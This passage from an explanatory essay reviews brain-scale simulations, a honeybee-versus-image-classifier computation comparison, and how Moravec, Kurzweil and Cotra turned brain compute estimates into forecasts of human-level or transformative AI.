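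The 2025 mouse simulation was both large and detailed. Its software, Neulite, divided each of the 9 million neurons into hundreds of compartments and tracked the voltage in each one. The run sustained an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, according to *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Each simulated second took up to 32 seconds to compute, so it required up to about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for each neuron and its synapses. That is about a million times the mechanistic method's central estimate of roughly 2 × 10⁴. Nobody knows how much of the extra detail matters to how a mouse's brain functions.

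The simulated cortex was at rest. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes 86 connected regions built from the institute's data on cell types and connections. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that the model lacked plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits behave) and detailed sensory input. He thought Fugaku could also simulate a whole monkey brain with 6 billion neurons, but stressed that being able to run a model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

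Among the human-scale models, the cerebellum simulation by Yamazaki and colleagues came closest to reproducing a specific behaviour. They tested it on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. Its Purkinje cells fired between 50 and 80 times per second, within the range measured in animals. The cerebellum's unusually regular structure makes it easier to wire up from statistics than the cortex.

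Lu and colleagues modelled the whole brain in 2024. They used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each small block of tissue contains and how likely any two blocks are to connect. They tuned a smaller network of 200 million neurons to match functional MRI scans, which track blood flow, and used the results to set up the full model. Its simulated scans correlated with real ones at 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, its predictions of how people would rate emotional pictures correlated with their actual ratings at about 0.66.

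These results are evidence that a cluster can run a network of this size and fit it to coarse measurements, but not that the network works the way a brain does. Each point in a functional MRI scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so many different patterns of spikes would match it equally well. The model also has only about 560 synapses per neuron, while Carlsmith assumes 1,000 to 10,000 for a real brain.

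The newest run, from September 2026, simulated twice as many synapses. Feng and colleagues used nodes of China's LineShine supercomputer with a combined peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The program sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of that peak, because simulated spikes are tiny messages that must reach scattered places in memory. The sustained rate was still 12 times the central estimate for a human brain.

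The model has simple neurons and fixed synapses, whose weights and delays Feng's group drew at random from bell curves. They left out plasticity because there isn't enough evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. Their main biological results are plots of 5,638 neurons from one area of the cortex. These neurons fire steadily in the normal version of the model and more irregularly in a version meant to represent epilepsy.

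To save memory, the program can regenerate each synapse from a random seed whenever a spike arrives instead of storing it. In tests on a small part of the brain, this and a compressed index cut memory use to about a fifth. Regenerating synapses works only because they never change and none needs a particular strength. In a real brain, synapse strengths hold much of what the animal has learned. Such a model lacks that information, and a random number generator can't recover it.

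### Hardware needs under two levels of detail

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated what it would take to simulate brains in real time at two levels of detail. The simpler scenario uses point neurons like those in Shiu's fly model, with synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more detailed scenario divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own Hodgkin-Huxley equations, so that the dendrites can do some computation. Synapses in this scenario also weaken or strengthen for a short time after they are used.

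| Brain | Neurons | Hardware for real-time simulation |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 300 | One modern GPU |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | One modern GPU |
| Mouse | 70 million | A small GPU cluster, with 5–10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 1–2 terabytes of memory |
| Human | 86 billion | A very large cluster, with about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1,000–3,000 terabytes of memory |

They made no computing estimate for the zebrafish larva because they couldn't find a reliable synapse count.

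The mouse figure in this table, from Zanichelli and colleagues' website, is 50 to 100 times the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s they give elsewhere. The lower figure is about what 70 million neurons would need at 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s each, so it probably leaves out the synapses. Synapses usually account for most of the computation when a program updates all of them at every time step. Updating every synapse at every step is also a large part of why the human figure is 5,000 times the central estimate. Updating them only when spikes arrive would reduce the human figure by a few orders of magnitude.

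xAI's Colossus cluster has enough raw speed for the human brain in either scenario. Whether it could run the simulation in real time depends on how quickly its chips can exchange data, which the estimates don't include.

Neither scenario is an upper limit. Both leave out neuromodulators, glia and the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so a person simulated this way could not remember anything new for long. They also cover only the computing needed to run a model. Fitting it to data could take a lot more, and Zanichelli and colleagues didn't find enough evidence to estimate how much.

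### The data that is missing

Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of biological data a more fundamental problem than memory or the links between chips. Even with unlimited hardware, a modeller would not have enough data to reproduce a mouse's brain.

Much of the brain's wiring is unknown. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is roughly 0.2% of the brain, and people have fully checked only about 2% of the neurons in the piece for errors. A similar piece of human cortex makes up less than a millionth of the brain. The first release of its data included 104 fully checked cells out of about 16,000, and each took an expert more than three and a half hours to check. At current speeds, scanning a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000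 electron microscopes.

A wiring diagram would not be enough, because it doesn't directly show how strongly each neuron affects the next. Some of this can be inferred from images, since Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that larger synapses in mouse cortex are stronger. But electron microscope images show little about the receptors and other molecules that determine how a synapse behaves.

Recordings of brain activity could fill some of these gaps, but no one has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and about half of a worm's neurons, usually at 1 to 30 images per second, which is too slow to separate many spikes. Recordings alone may not reveal how strong the synapses are, since different combinations of strengths can produce the same activity. Researchers would learn more by switching individual neurons on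 or off and measuring what changes.

The rules by which synapses change are even harder to measure. Learning can take hours or days, and the methods that show individual synapses across a whole brain destroy the tissue, so researchers get only one snapshot of each brain.

AI is already making some of this work cheaper. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, and a 2025 system called PATHFINDER made checking the reconstructions 84 times faster on high-quality images. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates that full emulations of the fruit fly and zebrafish brains were three to eight years away, and that a human emulation would probably take a few decades.

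A computer can far exceed the FLOP/s threshold for a brain and still lack the wiring, synapse strengths and learning rules that would make it behave like one. For the worm, most progress since 2011 has come from new recordings and better ways of fitting models to them.

### Does AI need a faithful copy?

An AI developer can reply that this matters little, because AI only has to do a brain's tasks. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, for example, describes how researchers recorded real flies walking and flying, then trained an artificial network to imitate those movements in a virtual body. The virtual fly can walk, fly along complicated paths and steer by sight, without a map of a fly's neurons. Max Schons, who led the 2025 emulation project, makes a similar comparison with language models, which reproduce some human behaviour without the brain's architecture.

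## Can AI systems with a honeybee's computing power do what a honeybee does?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report forecasting when AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra assumed that this "transformative" AI will need roughly as much computing power to run as a human brain does. To support this assumption, she claimed that vision models using about as much computing power as a bee's brain are about as capable as bees at visual tasks.

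Cotra also argued that if transformative AI needed ten orders of magnitude more computation than she estimated, the AI models of 2020 should have been nowhere near matching even a fruit fly. If it needed ten orders of magnitude less, they should already have been as capable as primates or large birds. Such comparisons can only reveal very large errors in her estimate.

Shor tested the bee claim on few-shot image classification, in which the learner sees one or a few labelled pictures of each category and then has to label a new one. Shor chose this task mainly because researchers had already run such tests on both bees and AI models. It also seemed more relevant to forecasting than some other tasks, because an AI that could learn new tasks from a few examples might be transformative. By contrast, a person adding two numbers uses a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer,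 but that comparison doesn't help forecast AGI.

### The maze

The bee results come from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues at the Australian National University published in 2004. They marked about 20 bees and trained them to fly through three chambers. The back wall of the first chamber had a picture on it, 18 centimetres across, called the sample, and each bee flew through a hole in it into the second chamber. From there, the bee could see four pictures on the far wall of the third chamber. Each had a tube in the middle, and the tube in the picture that matched the sample led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube a bee landed on as its choice.

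The pictures came from four categories: star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. In training, Zhang's group used one picture from each category, and one of the four choices was always identical to the sample. They changed the sample and shuffled the choices every ten minutes, so a bee couldn't succeed by remembering a position. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose the identical picture 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They did just as well with two sets of pictures they had never seen, scoring 62% and 61%.

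In the harder test, none of the options exactly matched the picture the bee had just seen. A bee might see a landscape from the training set and then have to choose among a different landscape, a stem and two flowers. The bees had learned only to find exact matches, but they chose the right category about 60% of the time.

Zhang's group tested several other explanations for the bees' success. When all the pictures were identical, the bees chose at random, so they weren't finding the sugar by smell. They could match colour pictures to grey versions, so they weren't relying on colour alone. In separate training, they learned to distinguish two pictures from the same category, so they weren't grouping pictures just because they couldn't tell them apart.

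The bees may still have used fairly simple cues, such as the sky above the horizon in every landscape or the symmetry of the round flowers. Zhang's group did not claim that a bee has a concept of a flower. An image classifier can use the same cues, so this doesn't rule out comparing the two.

Poor eyesight probably lowered the bees' scores. Shor estimated that each bee eye sees about 100 by 100 pixels, and that a picture viewed from the second chamber took up only about 20 by 20 of them. The bees were no better at finding an identical picture than at finding one from the same category, which suggests that their 60% score understates how well they can learn categories.

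### The network

Shor looked for AI models tested on similarly coarse pictures and chose the CIFAR-FS benchmark, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 categories. Given one labelled example from each of five categories, the models Shor found scored between about 70% and 90%. Shor chose MetaOptNet, the lowest-scoring model, because its score was closest to the bees'.

*Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019) describes MetaOptNet, which uses a 12-layer network to turn each picture into a list of numbers. A much simpler classifier then uses the lists for the five labelled examples to work out the boundaries between categories. On categories that the network had not seen in training, MetaOptNet was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

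The bees had only four options, which makes guessing easier, so Shor converted their score to its equivalent with five. The conversion treats a classifier as a set of yes-or-no detectors, one for each category, all with the same error rate. If the classifier picks at random among the categories whose detectors output yes, or among all the categories if none do, an error rate of 21% gives a score of 60% with four categories and 54% with five. Shor's version of the calculation gave about 55%. The network beat the bees on this measure, although the two kinds of flower in the maze may have been harder to tell apart than most CIFAR-FS categories.

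### A thousand times cheaper?

Shor estimated the network's computation from that of a similar network, ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and uses about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels. Scaling this down for fewer layers and pixels gives about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture.

For the bee, Shor counted only the mushroom bodies, a part of the brain involved in learning that contains about a third of its neurons. A third of the bee's total comes to about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. Shor assumed that a bee takes five seconds to classify a picture:

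4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

2 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 2 × 10⁷ = 1,000

Shor's estimate, which made the network seem to do the job with a thousandth of the bee's computation, is much too low. *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 12-layer network of this type needs 525 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for one picture of 32 by 32 pixels. That is about 10⁹ FLOP, or 50 times Shor's estimate. Shor's scaling ignored differences in design, such as ResNet-18's shrinking of each picture before most of the computation. With the corrected figure, the network uses about a twentieth of the bee's computation.

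But MetaOptNet also scored much higher than the bees. Lee and colleagues list an older network, with four layers of 64 filters each, that scored 55.5%, almost exactly the bees' converted score. Adding up the operations in each layer gives about 3 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture, or about 1/700 of the bee's computation. Shor's factor of 1,000 is therefore roughly right for this older network, but not for MetaOptNet.

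Another problem is that Shor counted the computation for only one picture. A bee in the maze looks at the sample and four choices, so a program doing the same task from scratch would have to process five.

The five seconds is also a guess. Zhang's group reported that each bee made about two visits during a ten-minute test. With around ten bees, that leaves 30 seconds per visit, and Shor chose five seconds "somewhat arbitrarily" as the time a bee spends classifying. If bees were as fast as people, at about ten images a second, they would look at five pictures in half a second.

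| Assumptions | Network (FLOP) | Bee (FLOP) | Bee ÷ network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's estimate | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1,000 |
| MetaOptNet, corrected | 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20 |
| Small network with the bees' score | 3 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 700 |
| MetaOptNet, five pictures | 5 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 4 |
| Small network, five pictures | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 140 |
| MetaOptNet, five pictures, bee takes half a second | 5 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.4 |
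| Small network, five pictures, bee takes half a second | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁹ | 14 |

In one of these cases the bee uses less computation than the network. Other choices would make the network compare better. Shor left out the optic lobes, which process vision and contain about half of the bee's brain cells. Including them seems fair, because the network has to process its own pictures, and would make the bee's figures about 2.5 times higher. The estimate of the bee's total computing power is also uncertain by a factor of 60 to 80 in either direction.

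Shor concluded that, given the uncertainties, a 1,000-fold gap was small enough to support Cotra's approach somewhat. The result is evidence against the idea that brains are millions of times more efficient than artificial networks, at least at this task. But it can't show whether a bee or a network of equal ability needs more computation, because the answer depends on which plausible assumptions are used.

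### Shah's objections

If Shor's result applied directly to the human brain, a transformative model would need only 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Cotra's forecast would move years earlier. Shor thought that the comparison was too uncertain to justify such a large change, and that it was biased against the bees in several ways.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the study for the Alignment Newsletter, made the main objection, which is that a model trained for a single task should be more efficient at it than an animal that evolved to do many things. Bees, for example, also use their eyes to detect movement and judge distance, while the network only has to extract what helps it classify pictures.

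Shah also suspected that bees would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as stylised drawings. Another reader recalled that bees were bad at abstract shapes, but Shor pointed to a 1996 experiment in which bees sorted abstract symbols by symmetry with about 85% accuracy. Nobody in the discussion had tested the network on drawings.

Shah's last point was that a bee may not always try to get the right answer. It might recognise the correct picture 90% of the time but go to it only 60% of the time, because it sometimes wants to do something else. This would be hard to distinguish from the effect of poor eyesight.

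Shah guessed that these problems should divide the factor by about 50, so that a transformative model would need a twentieth of a human brain's computing power. He expected transformative work to require broad understanding, though not as broad as a person's, so the saving should be much smaller than for a single-purpose classifier. He gave no calculation for the figure of 50.

The corrected figure for MetaOptNet is also 20, but only by coincidence. It comes from correcting the estimate of the network's computation and includes none of Shah's adjustments. Dividing that 20 by a further 50 gives 0.4, which would mean that a transformative model needs 2.5 times as much computing power as the brain. Dividing the small network's 700 by 50 gives 14.

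### Everything else a bee can do

Classifying pictures is a small part of what bees can do. Researchers have trained them to tell human faces apart, to distinguish Monet's paintings from Picasso's, and to count up to four landmarks. AI Impacts lists experiments in which insects had to learn abstract rules, such as choosing the option that matches something they have just seen. Bees can learn a new route to food in three or four visits if the route isn't too complicated. They also use the same million neurons to fly and find their way home.

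MetaOptNet can't do any of this. A reader of Shor's study suggested a broader test, in which existing programs would be combined into a bee-like drone to see how much of a bee's behaviour it reproduces. Nobody seems to have done this with a limit on the drone's computing power. Another forum commenter thought that a direct model of a honeybee's brain might not be built until after AGI, because there is so little money in it.

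Bees also learn from far fewer examples. The version of MetaOptNet that scored 72.8% trained on 80 categories of 600 photographs each, and it processed more than a million pictures, counting repeats. The bees trained on four pictures, although they saw them many times. Shor suspected that most of this repetition taught them how the maze worked, not what the pictures looked like.

On the other hand, evolution and earlier foraging may have taught a bee a lot about flowers and horizons, and researchers can't list everything it has seen the way they can list every picture a network has been shown. They could avoid the problem by giving bees a completely unnatural task, but then there would be no reason to expect a bee's brain to do it efficiently. Shor thought the maze was a reasonable compromise, because the bees would rarely have seen flowers from those angles, and they recognised the flowers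 no better than the other pictures.

One reader objected that Shor had compared only the computation needed to run the two systems, while most of the computation in AI goes into training. MetaOptNet's training took at least 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, assuming each picture shown required three times the computation of a single pass. On the central estimate, a bee's whole brain does that much computation in a little over three days, and Zhang's experiment lasted eleven days. Training the network therefore probably took no more computation than a bee's brain does in a few lifetimes. The comparison would change if evolution counted as part of the bee's training.

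Shor thought a bee's learning during its lifetime might be more like a language model such as GPT-3 learning from examples in its prompt than like the model's training. Evolution would then be the counterpart of training, and nobody knows how much computation evolution would correspond to.

### Comparing parameters with synapses

Another way to compare a brain with a network is to match synapses with parameters, the numbers that a network learns. MetaOptNet has 12.4 million parameters, according to *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022). A bee has about a billion synapses, or 80 times as many. The small network that matched the bees' score has about 110,000 parameters, so a bee has about 9,000 times as many synapses.

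These ratios exaggerate the difference. An image network applies the same few parameters at every position in a picture, so it can use each one hundreds of times. A brain can't reuse synapses this way, so it needs separate ones for each part of the visual field.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has also worked in neuroscience, made this kind of comparison for people. Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which are important for language, take up about 6% of the human cortex, and Millidge estimated that they contain 400 to 700 million neurons. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, that gives 400 to 700 billion synapses, close to the 540 billion parameters of PaLM, a language model that Google released in 2022. Millidge judged that models of that size were roughly as good at language as people, better at some things and worse at others. This suggested that a parameter might contribute about as much to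 language ability as a synapse does.

The match is less exact than it looks. Millidge gives 16 billion neurons for the cortex, and six per cent of that is nearly a billion. A cortical neuron may have up to 10,000 synapses, which would bring the total to almost 10 trillion synapses.

Millidge's own figures for the other senses also fit badly:

| Ability | Synapses in the human brain | Parameters in an AI model |
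|---|---|---|
| Language | 400–700 billion | 540 billion (PaLM) |
| Hearing | 700 billion–1 trillion | 1.2 billion (Whisper, which transcribes speech) |
| Vision | 3–5 trillion | 900 million (Stable Diffusion, which generates images) |

Whisper transcribes speech almost as well as people do with less than a five-hundredth of the synapses. Millidge suggested that either the brain is inefficient at hearing or it does much more than turn speech into text. The brain also does more in vision, where it interprets a continuous moving scene. The gap of hundreds or thousands of times is similar to the one for the bee, and both may exist because the model does only a small part of what the brain area does. If so, the match for language could be luck.

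### Impressive at what?

Cotra also compared the honeybee with DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar uses about as much computing power as a bee's brain when it plays, and Cotra thought the two were about equally impressive. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Biological Anchors*, "I have no idea what this means. Impressive at what?"

The objection seems right to me as a matter of measurement, because a bee can't play *StarCraft* and AlphaStar can't find nectar.

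No experiment can measure them on one scale, so people who disagree about which is more impressive cannot settle it. In the maze, at least, the bee and the network do similar tasks that can be scored.

### Newer work on bee vision

In 2025 a group including HaDi MaBouDi published a model of how bees see patterns. Bees scan a picture as they fly past it rather than taking it in all at once. The model does the same, using simulated neurons that first learned from natural images. Yale Scientific reports that it could tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign and recognise human faces, as real bees do. Its accuracy reached 98% when it scanned the lower half of a symbol at moderate speed, and fell when it scanned too fast or from too far away. MaBouDi argues that scanning lets bees get the information they need with fewer neurons.

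These tests are based on classic bee experiments, so they are closer to a like-for-like comparison than CIFAR-FS is. But the patterns are mostly much simpler than photographs, and the journal's editors considered the model's biological plausibility somewhat limited. If MaBouDi is right about scanning, Shor's comparison may also have unfairly disadvantaged the network, which received each picture only once and from a fixed position.

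Small vision models have also become good at learning from a few examples. Wibowo and colleagues built one that runs on a 60-milliwatt chip. After training on 60 categories, it can learn a new one from five pictures in about a quarter of a second, using as little as 12 millijoules. The largest version for such chips needs 3 × 10⁸ FLOP per picture, so a computer with a bee's estimated speed could process about 40 pictures a second. That version averaged 66.5% accuracy as the number of categories grew from 60 to 100, a much harder test than choosing among four.

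Some engineers are trying to copy insects more directly. James Marshall, a biologist and computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, co-founded the company Opteran to develop AI inspired by bee brains. Fortune (2022) reports that he thinks AI research has learned too little from biology. Elisabetta Chicca, who designs chips modelled on insect brains, told the European Commission that researchers still don't fully understand these brains, so designers have to guess how parts of them work.

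### No equivalent test for the rat

No one seems to have done a comparable study of rats, giving them and an AI model the same task and estimating the computation each used. One forum commenter proposed training a network to match a cat's visual cortex at recognising images.

A rat study would face the same problems as Shor's, and some would be worse. On the central estimate, a rat's brain does 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP in five seconds, enough to run MetaOptNet on about 14,000 pictures. If a rat took that long to choose between four pictures, the network would look thousands of times more efficient, mostly because the task would use so little of what the rat can do. A fairer test would use tasks that demand much more of the rat, such as finding its way around a new place, handling objects and remembering where it left food, and would need one AI system that could do all of them.

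## How have brain estimates been turned into dates for AI?

To turn a brain estimate into a date, a forecaster has to decide what needs to become affordable and estimate how quickly computing will get cheaper. Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a computer fast enough to *run* a human-level mind would cost about as much as a home computer. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to *train* one. Cannell also used training compute, but based the amount on how much a brain computes before adulthood.

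### What did Moravec predict?

Writers on AI have credited Moravec with predicting human-level AI for 2010, the 2020s and 2028. All three dates have some basis in his work, but they refer to different computers and are mostly about hardware.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ operations per second. If prices kept falling at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. These dates imply a 10,000-fold fall in price over about twenty years, or a halving every 18 months. The 2010 date was only for a supercomputer with enough raw speed, whether or not anyone had a program for it.

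The date of 2028 is for a $10,000 computer. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalled that his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, had put humanlike performance in such machines forty years away, which gives 2028. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he remembered the forecast as "about 2020 or 2030". The book's date for the robots themselves was later. Kirkus Reviews quotes its opening, in which Moravec expects robots with human intelligence to be "common within fifty years", or by 2038.

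Moravec made his forecast for the 2020s ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He used a higher estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second, because he now scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. He expected the biggest supercomputers to be more than fast enough within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when there were already so many people. He thought AI would have to wait for cheap hardware, and expected $1,000 computers to reach the required speed in the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots*, a popular article from about a year later, he gave 2040 as the date for a robot with a person's intellectual abilities.

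| Forecast | Brain estimate (per second) | Supercomputer fast enough | Personal computer fast enough | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Before 2010 | About 2028 for $10,000, 2030 for $1,000 | Robots common by 2038 |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10¹⁴ | About 2008 | 2020s, for $1,000 | 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 2001–08 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | By 2010 | 2020 or 2023, for $1,000 | 2029 |

### From lizards to people

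Moravec also expected four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade, with computing power to match first a lizard, then a mouse, a monkey and finally a person.

| Robot's abilities | Instructions per second | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5 × 10⁹ | 2010 |
| Mouse | 10¹¹ | 2020 |
| Monkey | 5 × 10¹² | 2030 |
| Human | 10¹⁴ | 2040 |

The lizard robot would do simple chores but couldn't adapt to anything its programmers hadn't foreseen. The mouse robot would learn from rewards and punishments, and the monkey robot would rehearse tasks in a simulated world before trying them.

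Computing power grows 20,000-fold over the thirty years of this schedule, doubling about every two years. According to Moravec, the power available at a given price was doubling every year in the 1990s. The schedule therefore left a lot of room for slower hardware progress or software delays, though he didn't say how much he had allowed for either.

Moravec gave no date for the honeybee, but his figures imply one. He put a housefly with 100,000 neurons at 10⁸ instructions per second, or 1,000 for each neuron. At that rate, a honeybee with a million neurons would need 10⁹, a speed high-end desktop computers had reached by 1999. For the rat he estimated 5 × 10¹⁰, about a sixtieth of the central estimate from the mechanistic method.

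Moravec thought software would keep up with hardware because he believed AI had stalled for lack of computing power. From 1960 to 1990, researchers were stuck with computers that did about a million instructions per second. Faster computers existed, but AI groups had less and less money for each machine. When the power available to them began doubling every year, programs that read text, recognised speech and drove cars soon followed.

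Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second when choosing moves, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, in which case the near-even match supported the estimate. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a third would also have sounded plausible if Deep Blue had needed ten times as much computing power to win.

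The argument from AI's history is better. Moravec said it would count against this argument if robots had enough computing power to match an animal's whole brain and still couldn't learn some of its skills, because brains must then have some ability that computers lack.

### Kurzweil's curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, ten times the central estimate.

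He then fitted a curve to the price of computing, using 49 machines from the twentieth century. Moravec's 1988 forecast assumed that the doubling time would stay the same. Kurzweil thought it was shrinking, from three years early in the century to about one year by the end, so his curve has an exponential inside an exponent:

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11

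For 2023, the power of 3.4 is about 4.5. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16, so $1,000 should buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. That is half of what he thought a brain needed, and the curve reaches the full amount within about a year.

In the same essay, Kurzweil also wrote that personal computers would match the brain "by around 2020". The curve gives about 10¹⁵ calculations per second for that year, a twentieth of his estimate for the brain. He repeated the 2020 date in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). By then he had published a book whose appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, halves the brain estimate to 10¹⁶ and gives 2023, the same year as the curve.

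The 2023 date also depends on an assumption about hardware. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil counted the kind of calculation that neural networks do, and assumed that special circuits could do it at least 100 times more cheaply than an ordinary processor. He estimated that this made the date about six years earlier, so on ordinary processors it would have been closer to 2029.

With growth this fast, the brain estimate has little effect on the date. Using the central estimate of 2 × 10¹⁵ instead of 2 × 10¹⁶ moves it from about 2024 to 2021. This is also why Moravec and Kurzweil both arrived at the 2020s even though their brain estimates differ by a factor of 200.

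*The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), an account of Kurzweil's 2005 book, reports that a $1,000 computer could already emulate an insect's brain, and that reaching the billion times more power needed for a human's would take around 20 years. A billionfold increase in that time is 30 doublings, or one every eight months. The gap between insect and human brains is probably much smaller. On the central estimates, a human brain needs about 150,000 times as much computing power as a honeybee's.

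Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come mostly from scanning the brain and copying its design. In Scientific American, he wrote that people would have largely mastered the software by 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* gives the same year for a machine passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by talking to both.

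His well-known date of 2045 for the "singularity" uses a larger benchmark, all living human brains combined. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument, these brains together do about 10²⁶ calculations per second, and $1,000 will buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. Non-biological intelligence would then vastly exceed human intelligence.

### Cotra's training requirement

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, centred her forecast on the computation needed to produce the software, which neither Moravec nor Kurzweil had estimated. She estimated how much training compute a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms, then asked when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, called this, with some caveats, the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew of.

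Cotra began with Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10¹⁶ for the first transformative model, which she thought would probably be less efficient than a brain refined by evolution. Her estimate was a wide distribution, with 10¹⁶ near the middle.

A network that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, based on the ratio in existing networks. Cotra inferred from experiments on smaller networks that the amount of training data needed grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, so ten times as many parameters need about six times as much data. The transformative model would need about 10¹⁵ data points.

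How much computation each data point takes depends on the "horizon length", which is how long the model has to work before it finds out whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. One that learns to run a company might have to wait months to see whether a decision was good, and it would be using computation the whole time. This gives:

10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 10¹⁵ data points × horizon in seconds = training compute

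Training takes 10³¹ FLOP with a horizon of one second and nearly 10³⁶ FLOP with a horizon of a day. Nobody knew which horizon transformative AI would need, so Cotra divided the possibilities into three ranges. She added three more anchors, based on a human lifetime, the genome and evolution, and gave each of the six a weight.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
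| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain does by age 32 | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback comes after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹–10³⁴ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback comes after 17 minutes to 12 days | 10³⁴–10³⁷ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback comes after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷–10⁴⁰ | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
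| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have done since they first evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The other 10% covers the possibility that all of these figures are too low. The ranges for the three horizons come from the rounded formula above. Scott Alexander's summary gives single figures of 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶, each just below the bottom of its range.

The lifetime anchor is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s multiplied by 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP, before any allowance for AI learning less efficiently than a child. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so this much computation would have cost about $10 million. If human-level AI had been that cheap, someone would probably have built it, which is a good reason to give the anchor little weight.

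The genome anchor treats evolution as the training process and the genome, about 750 million bytes, as the trained parameters. That is a small number of parameters, but the feedback is very slow because an animal has to grow up and reproduce first.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time:

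10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10⁴⁵ instead, but the product of these figures is 10⁴¹. The least certain figure may be the 10⁴ FLOP/s for each worm. The formula used for the honeybee gives about 3 million FLOP/s for the nematode *C. elegans*, and using that value would raise the total to 3 × 10⁴³.

### From FLOP to a year

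How much training a developer can afford depends on the price of computing, the money available and the quality of the algorithms. Effective compute is the number of FLOP that developers can buy, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms since 2020.

Cotra assumed that the FLOP a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP, after which it could grow only as fast as the economy.

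There was less evidence on progress in algorithms. Hernandez and Brown had found that an image classifier from 2019 needed 44 times less training than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the training needed had halved about every 16 months. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can yet do. She settled on gains of about 30% a year, and wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

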